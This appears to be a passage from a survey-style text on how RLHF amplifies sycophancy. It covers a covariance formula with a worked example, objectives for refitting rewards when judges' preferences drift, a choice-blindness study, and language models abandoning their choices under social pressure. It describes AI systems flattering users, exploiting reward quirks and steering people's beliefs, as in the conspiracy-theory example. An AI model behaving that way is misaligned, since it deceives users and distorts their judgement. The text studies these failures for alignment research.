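### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when one round of training makes a model more agreeable. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. In the notation used for the KL-penalised optimum,

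$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

Sycophancy rises exactly when agreement is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference policy's responses. If the penalty is strong, we can just compare the average reward of agreeing responses with that of corrections, but if it is weak, a few very high rewards can outweigh the difference in averages.

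For example, suppose that half the reference policy's responses agree with the user and half correct the user. Every correction scores 0.5. Of the agreeing responses, 95% score 0 and 5% score 2, perhaps because they are especially charming. Agreeing responses have the lower average score, 0.1. After training, they make up 44% of responses at $\beta = 1$, 58% at $\beta = 0.5$, and nearly 100% at $\beta = 0.1$. A developer who checked only average rewards would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

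Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward to people's comparisons, and report that rewards favouring agreement were common and caused drift in every configuration they tested. They derive a penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. Like Wen and colleagues, they hold the reward fixed. In a loop, the trained policy would supply the responses for the next comparisons, and if the judges still favoured agreement, their answers would confirm the bias.

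### Which preference should the reward model follow?

A judge's answer can change for different reasons, which call for different responses. The judge may misreport a preference that hasn't changed, as when they mistake an unreadable program for a correct one. The judge's preferences may change, as when a reader develops a taste for outrage. Or the judge may get better at judging, as when a programmer is shown a subtle bug and starts checking for it.

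A standard fit treats all three alike. Suppose a judge prefers frank corrections to agreement 70% of the time in the first round, but only 40% of the time after months of agreeable answers. These rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.85 and −0.41. Pooling equal numbers of comparisons from both periods gives a win rate of 55% and a gap of 0.20, which doesn't match the judge's preferences in either period. Using only the latest comparisons gives a gap of −0.41, whether the judge became wiser or merely got used to praise.

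Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with one for each state of mind that a person might be in, and ask which one should evaluate the system's actions. They illustrate the difficulty with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. By his feelings at each moment, the first exposure scores −100 and every later one +100, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. They compare eight possible objectives, of which these five are the most relevant to refitting a reward model:

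| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | Early preferences become locked in, even if the person would have outgrown them |
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person afterwards | Objections from before the influence count for nothing |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't get credit for improving the person's judgement beyond that |
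| Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as if the system did nothing | Often the only acceptable choice is to do nothing |

They consider standard RLHF similar to the third, because people judge responses after reading them. They conclude that each of the eight either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Regular refitting doesn't solve this, because a person whose preferences the system has locked in may express the same preferences again.

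Asking judges to explain their choices doesn't reliably show whether a preference is stable or manufactured. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online participants to choose the better of two chatbot responses and then justify their choice. On 200 trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected as though they had chosen it. Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and many gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected.

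The experimenter, not a trained policy, made the swaps after the participants had chosen, so real annotation would have recorded their original choices correctly. The result shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a settled preference, not that 91% of preference labels are wrong. But Wu cites earlier experiments in which similar swaps affected people's later choices of faces and their voting intentions. If those findings hold, a system that misdescribed its users' past preferences could change their later ones.

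Language models aren't a safe substitute for human judges here. Wu gave 15 models a similar test. Most detected the error when the experimenter calmly attributed the wrong choice to them, but under explicit social pressure the median model abandoned its choice 91% of the time.

When judges misreport their preferences, the reward model should predict what they would say with enough time and information. Developers can estimate this by carefully rechecking some comparisons, using experts or known answers, and giving those checks more weight than quick approval. If the judges' answers move closer to the careful checks over time, the judges are improving, and their later answers should get more weight than their earlier ones.

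When judges' tastes change, there is no correct answer to check their new judgments against. A developer can at least find out whether the policy caused the change by giving the same new pairs to two groups of judges, one that has worked with the policy for months and one that hasn't. If the groups disagree, someone has to decide whether the experienced judges have learned something or merely adapted to the policy, because the comparisons can't show which. Pooling all the rounds doesn't avoid this decision, since the fitted reward then depends on how many comparisons the developer happened to collect before and after the judges changed.
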